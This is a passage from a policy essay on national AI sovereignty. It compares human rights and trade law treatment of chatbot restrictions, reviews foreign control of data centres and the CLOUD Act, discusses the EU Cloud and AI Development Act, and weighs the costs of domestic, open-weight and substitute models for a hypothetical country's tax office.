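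Human rights law and trade law condemn different abuses, as these measures show if A has opened its market for computer services:

| A's measure | Under Article 19 | Under GATS |
|---|---|---|
| Every chatbot must refuse to criticise the government | Breach | Probably allowed, because it treats all suppliers alike |
| Only foreign chatbots must disclose political instructions | Probably allowed | Breach, unless an exception applies |
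| A blocks B's chatbot to help a local rival | Breach | Breach |
| The tax office buys only a local model | No restriction on users | Allowed, because these rules exempt government purchases |

A separate WTO agreement on government purchases might still stop the tax office from excluding foreign models, if A has joined it.

Neither the provider nor its users can bring a WTO case. B's government has to do it, and winning may not achieve much. Antigua won a case against US gambling restrictions, but the United States kept them. Antigua then asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, and the arbitrators allowed $21 million. Since December 2019 the Appellate Body hasn't had enough members to hear appeals, so a government that loses can often stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing.

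## Does a right of control need domestic infrastructure to have effect?

Antigua won its gambling case, but the United States kept its restrictions. A could likewise be legally right about the chatbot but unable to change anything. How much that matters depends on what A wants to do. It can pass a disclosure rule or order a block without owning any AI chips, and it can test the chatbot from a few ordinary accounts. But to keep the tax office's enquiry service running after the provider leaves, A needs another model and machines to run it on.

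To replace a system, a country needs operational as well as legal sovereignty. Cruzes treats operational sovereignty as a matter of degree, because electricity, cooling and network connections limit what a country can do. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working in step, so they have to be housed together at a site with enough power. Answering users' questions is easier to spread across several sites, since each can run its own copy of the finished model. A country may therefore be able to run a model long before it could train one.

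### Who runs the data centres outside the United States?

Many governments want data centres on their own soil because they expect to control them. To examine this expectation, Richardson and colleagues listed 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. In 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each of 193 countries, searched by hand where it found nothing clear, and checked every entry. They recorded each project's operator, the company that ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it. Because companies seldom publish how many chips they have, the researchers used reported investment, $360 billion in all, as a rough measure of computing power.

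| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| From another country | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies operated fewer than one in five projects but almost half by value, because they ran many of the largest. They had some role, as operator, funder, hardware supplier or owner, in projects worth 68% of all investment and 93% of AI investment. Richardson and colleagues give no separate figure for ownership. The 93% figure is also too high as a measure of American control, since a company that has only sold the chips has much less say over a data centre than the company that runs it.

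The researchers could not identify an operator for more than a third of the investment. The American share would be 48% if none of the unidentified operators were American and 84% if all of them were. The researchers say that foreign companies operated about 53% of the total, but they count Chinese operators as foreign, and most of the Chinese investment was in China. Excluding the Chinese investment, the foreign share is about 49%.

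A foreign operator's nationality gives its home state what Richardson and colleagues call a jurisdictional hook, a legal basis for claiming authority over something otherwise outside its reach. The United States can give orders to an American company about its machines in Norway, even though Norway has a territorial claim to the same machines. By this measure, the United States has a claim over roughly 76% of the world's computing capacity: the 54% on its own soil, plus 48% of the capacity elsewhere. Richardson and colleagues call this an initial estimate.

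How much control a state gains from authority over a data center operator depends on what the operator does. Equinix, an American operator, mainly rents space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. A state could order Equinix to cut the power, but Equinix usually couldn't hand over the files on a customer's machines. Amazon also runs the servers, so it could often do both.

### What the CLOUD Act reaches

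In 2013, American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant didn't cover data stored in Ireland. The government took the case to the Supreme Court, but before the Court ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018. The act requires communications and cloud companies under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it.

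To obtain data stored abroad, US investigators serve an order on a company in the United States, and the company's staff retrieve the data from the foreign server. No American officer crosses a border, so the United States can argue that it enforces its law only at home. The state where the server is located can reply that the search takes place on its territory.

The act gives the American government only limited access to data on foreign servers. Investigators generally need a judge's warrant, based on evidence of a crime, to read the contents of messages. A company can ask a court to cancel the order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure could break the law of a country that has signed an agreement under the act, such as Britain or Australia. In other cases, the company has to rely on the judge to give weight to foreign law.

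Suppose A's tax office moves its enquiries to a data centre in A that B's provider runs, and B has a law like the CLOUD Act. A's police could now enter the building, but B could still order the provider to hand over copies of the enquiries. A French Senate inquiry raised this problem in June 2025, when it asked Microsoft's legal director in France to guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French approval. He said under oath that he couldn't, but that such a transfer had never happened.

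Encryption solves part of the problem. If only the tax office holds the keys to its stored enquiries, the provider can hand over nothing but scrambled text. But a model has to read an enquiry to answer it, so the text must be readable on the chip while the model runs. Some chips can hide the text from the data centre's operator even then, but the office has to trust the chip's maker instead.

The CLOUD Act covers access to data and gives no power to switch off a model. The United States used export law to do that in June 2026, and its order applied to foreign customers wherever the machines were located. A company can also cut off a customer on its own initiative. Yew and colleagues mention that Microsoft ended an Israeli military unit's access to a cloud service in 2025.

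### Sovereignty as a product

Companies that must obey such orders now sell "sovereign" clouds, data centres and models to other governments. Yew and colleagues studied how these companies advertise their products, especially NVIDIA, the dominant American maker of AI chips. NVIDIA defines sovereign AI as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks, which means a country can become more sovereign under this definition by buying more NVIDIA chips.

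The sale often includes training and software. NVIDIA has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India. Its NeMo tools for building models are open source, but a customer needs a licence to use them in a live service, starting at $4,500 per chip per year, or about $4.6 million a year for 1,024 chips. A's engineers might learn a lot from such a deal, but most of their skills might apply only to one company's products. NVIDIA promises governments control, but it also offers businesses "self-sovereign AI" to help them deal with government scrutiny.

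Yew and colleagues compare sellers of sovereign AI with oil companies, which used similar marketing and training. Aramco, then an American company, called its business in Saudi Arabia a partnership and hired historians to write about its role in building the nation. In Iran, the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company answered disputes over its concession with complicated royalty formulas, which shifted the argument from who should control the oil to how royalties should be calculated. New contracts in the 1970s gave oil-producing states more formal ownership, but a state that couldn't check what a company was doing still had little real authority over it. The companies had mostly trained local workers to operate foreign equipment, and did their engineering and research elsewhere.

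A country could legally own a data centre and still need the provider to update, repair and explain everything in it. Iran's nationalisation of its oil industry in 1951 similarly showed how little formal ownership can achieve. A British-led boycott kept most of the oil off the market, and in 1953 a coup backed by Britain and the United States removed the prime minister.

The comparison with oil holds less well for what a government has after a takeover. Iran still had the oil in the ground, but if country A seized the provider's data centre, it would get chips that go out of date within a few years and perhaps an encrypted model that it couldn't open. Country A also has less bargaining power than Saudi Arabia had, because the oil companies had to drill where the oil was, while the provider could lose A's custom and keep most of its business.

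A also has an advantage that the oil states lacked, because an open-weight model, unlike oil, can be copied by anyone at almost no cost.

### The EU's proposals

The EU has begun to write its own definition of a sovereign cloud. On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, a second law to support chip making, a strategy for open-source software and a plan for AI in energy. According to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), three non-EU companies hold more than 70% of the European cloud market, and European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* notes that a leading American model was suspended nine days after the proposals.

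The act would set four levels of assurance for cloud services that public bodies buy. The table draws on the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) and, for level 4, on the law firm Covington's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (Inside Global Tech, 2026).

| Level | Main conditions | May a foreign company control the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machines and customer data in the EU | Yes, unless its home state demands early reports of software flaws |
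| 2 | Staff in the EU too, and a plan for replacing foreign software | Yes, if it can prevent foreign access, disruption and embargoes |
| 3 | Staff who are EU citizens | Only if the Commission has approved its home state |
| 4 | No foreign control over the software's design or development | No |

American companies could meet the condition about software flaws, but it would probably exclude Chinese cloud companies even from level 1, because since 2021 China has required companies to report newly found flaws to the government.

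Level 2 is harder to judge. It would require a foreign-controlled provider to show that its home state couldn't interrupt the service or make it apply an embargo. An American company could hardly show this unless its European branch held its own copy of the model and could lawfully ignore instructions from headquarters. Even then, the branch might obey an order if refusing exposed its parent company to criminal penalties.

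In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), written with Zuzanna Warso, Irion expects the act to preserve the status quo. About 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1, because only those that help preserve public order could require a higher level. Irion also objects that the levels cover software but not hardware. This gap is real but may be unavoidable for now. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify, so a strict hardware rule might leave public bodies with almost nothing to buy.

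Public buyers would also have to consider how much a bidder contributes to European technology, but Inside Global Tech reports a suggested limit of 15 points out of 120 for this, so a clearly better foreign bid could still win. The target for open source is also small. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) puts it at €2 billion over seven years. Per year, that is about 0.1% of the €264 billion the EU spends annually on American IT products and services.

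The act was still going through the legislative process in mid-November. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that some non-EU companies and groups consider it discriminatory. Supporters in the European Parliament have given them some grounds for suspicion. They want the act to help Europe's technology industry compete as well as give Europe more control, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). Rules that keep services such as hospitals running are easier to defend against this charge than rules that win business for local companies.

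### What the remedies cost

A state that wants more operational control has several options, which it can combine:

| Remedy | What A gains | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic model | Control over training, answers and supply | Chips, electricity and skilled staff | A falls behind, or can't import new chips |
| Open-weight model on local machines | A copy that nobody can withdraw | Running, testing and adapting it | Slants from training; no newer version |
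| Rule-enforcing layer over a foreign model | Checks, records and a way to stop each use | Turning law into software | The model behind it disappears |
| Contractual exit rights | Notice, and data it can take elsewhere | A higher price and a substitute kept ready | B's order overrides the contract |
| Capacity shared with other states | A scale A couldn't afford alone | Giving partners a say | Partners fall out |

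A domestic model gives A the most control and uses the most resources. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the yearly impact of a cluster of 1,024 chips, which is modest by industry standards and probably too small to train a leading model. In the United Arab Emirates, evaporative cooling would use 34.3 million litres of water, though immersing the chips in a cooling fluid would reduce that to 0.57 million. The cluster would emit 14,330 tonnes of carbon dioxide in Bangladesh, compared with 1,964 in Kenya and 412 in Sweden. These are rough figures based on national averages, but they show that the same computing can do far more environmental damage in one country than in another.

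Building a national model may also harm the people who prepare its training data. Yew and colleagues cite hourly rates at the data company Scale of $21.55 for work in German and $1.43 for work in Telugu, an Indian language. If A hired a foreign company to build a model in A's language, its speakers could be badly paid for work on a product that someone else controlled.

Syed and colleagues prefer small models and adapted open-weight ones for countries with few resources. A's tax office would need little computing power. Its model answers about 667 enquiries a day, or one every two minutes, which a single machine with eight chips should handle easily. The type of machine in Syed and colleagues' estimates draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. With a generous 80% added for cooling and other overheads, it would use about 161,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about €32,000 at €0.20 per kilowatt-hour.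 The machine, a spare and the staff would cost much more, but a tax office could still afford the total.

Serving the 3 million private users would be a much bigger job. If each asked five questions a day, a replacement service would have to answer about 174 every second on average. A's government needn't run that service itself, since several local companies could offer open-weight models and compete for users.

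Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Running one locally keeps the tax office's enquiries out of China, but the model may keep political slants from its training. Other developers can sometimes remove these slants. In February 2025, Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Hidden faults are harder to find than political slants. A Chinese developer could also stop publishing new versions, by choice or on its government's orders. A's copy would still work but would gradually fall behind.

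A could instead keep the foreign model and put its own software between the model and the public. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a system for AI agents. A public register would tie each agent to a legally responsible person or organisation, software would check the agent's actions against legal rules as it worked, and a "legal kill switch" would end the agent's authority. A's tax office could use a simpler version that compared each answer with current tax rules and passed doubtful ones to staff. If it wrongly stopped 1% of the 20,000 answers in the busy month, staff would have 200 more enquiries to handle.

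Such a layer gives A control over what the office tells people, but it can't keep the model available. It also works poorly for private use. To check residents' own conversations, A would have to route them all through its software, which would let the government read every question they asked.

The exit rights in the EU's Data Act, as adopted in 2023, let most cloud customers switch providers with at most two months' notice, and the act bans switching fees from January 2027. The Commission admits that the act doesn't create competitive European services to switch to. Data is also easier to move than working practices. A tax office that has written its instructions, tests and staff training around one model may find that another responds quite differently to the same instructions.

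Sharing costs with other states makes a domestic model more affordable. If a decent model cost €300 million a year to build and maintain, each of A's 10 million residents would pay €30 a year. Ten states of A's size could reduce that to €3. But if they put the machines in one country, the other nine would again depend on a foreign government. They could ask the host for an immunity like the one Switzerland grants CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose premises Swiss officials may not enter without its consent. They could also keep a copy of the weights in each country, though this would increase the risk of theft.

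### Self-sufficiency or a real option to leave

Belli (2026) argues in a Carnegie Endowment essay, *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, that AI self-sufficiency is impossible for most countries and that they should instead aim for agency, interoperability, and openness. Agency is the capacity to make meaningful choices while depending on others, such as switching providers or imposing conditions on them. Interoperability makes those choices practical, because common standards let a customer move data and software between systems. Openness, through published code and models, makes it easier for new developers to enter the market. Belli applies these aims to eight parts of an AI system, from data and energy to education and safety rules.

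Belli would judge any "sovereign" project by whether it increases a country's ability to choose, reduces its dependence on one supplier, and stays open without creating new weaknesses. A local data centre that runs only one foreign company's model would fail this test. An open-weight model might also fail if nobody in the country could change or inspect it. Belli recommends joint purchasing and shared computing centres, but concedes that unequal partners with different interests will find them hard to sustain.

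Belli's proposal is sensible, but it sets two different standards. Belli defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to "understand, develop, and regulate" AI systems, but then treats the ability to switch providers and set conditions as what matters. A country could have that ability without developing any system of its own. It would also need providers that don't all depend on the same government, since common standards do little against an export order.

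The argument from governing capacity requires that A's tax office can keep answering taxpayers, but A doesn't have to make its own AI, just as a government can run hospitals without making its own medicines. How much capacity A needs at home depends on how long a service can stop. The tax office could tolerate a two-day delay, so a tested substitute is enough. An ambulance service that used AI to dispatch crews might not be able to tolerate ten minutes, so it would need a second system already running on machines that B couldn't reach.

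Suppose a tested substitute costs the tax office €200,000 a year and cuts the interruption from 18 days to two. Missed enquiries then fall from 12,000 to about 1,300. At €15 each, the office saves around €160,000 each time B cuts it off. On those figures alone, the substitute covers its cost only if B does so more than once a year. Under the argument from governing capacity, taxpayers' lost time and missed deadlines can also be counted, but if a cut-off is very unlikely, a cheaper plan with temporary staff may be better.

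On Pettit's version of the self-determination argument, the substitute may be worth having even if A never uses it, because the finance minister would have less to fear from B. It also strengthens A's regulatory powers, because a threat to exclude the provider is more believable when A's own tax office could keep working without the provider.

Self-determination doesn't require self-sufficiency either. A's people can decide through their own institutions to rely on a foreign model, and they would have less control over their common life if they had to spend the school budget on chips. But self-determination may require something the market doesn't supply. If every available model handles A's language badly, parents who are free to switch have nothing better to switch to. A, perhaps with neighbours who speak the same language, would then have good reason to pay to adapt an open-weight model.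 Yew and colleagues mention that the Singaporean government's SEA-LION model has a reputation for handling Indonesian languages better than leading companies' models.

A contractual right to leave is weak evidence that A could leave. The tax office could test this by disconnecting the foreign model for one ordinary day each quarter and answering every enquiry with the substitute. If staff had to reconnect the model before the day ended, this would show that A still depended on B's permission.
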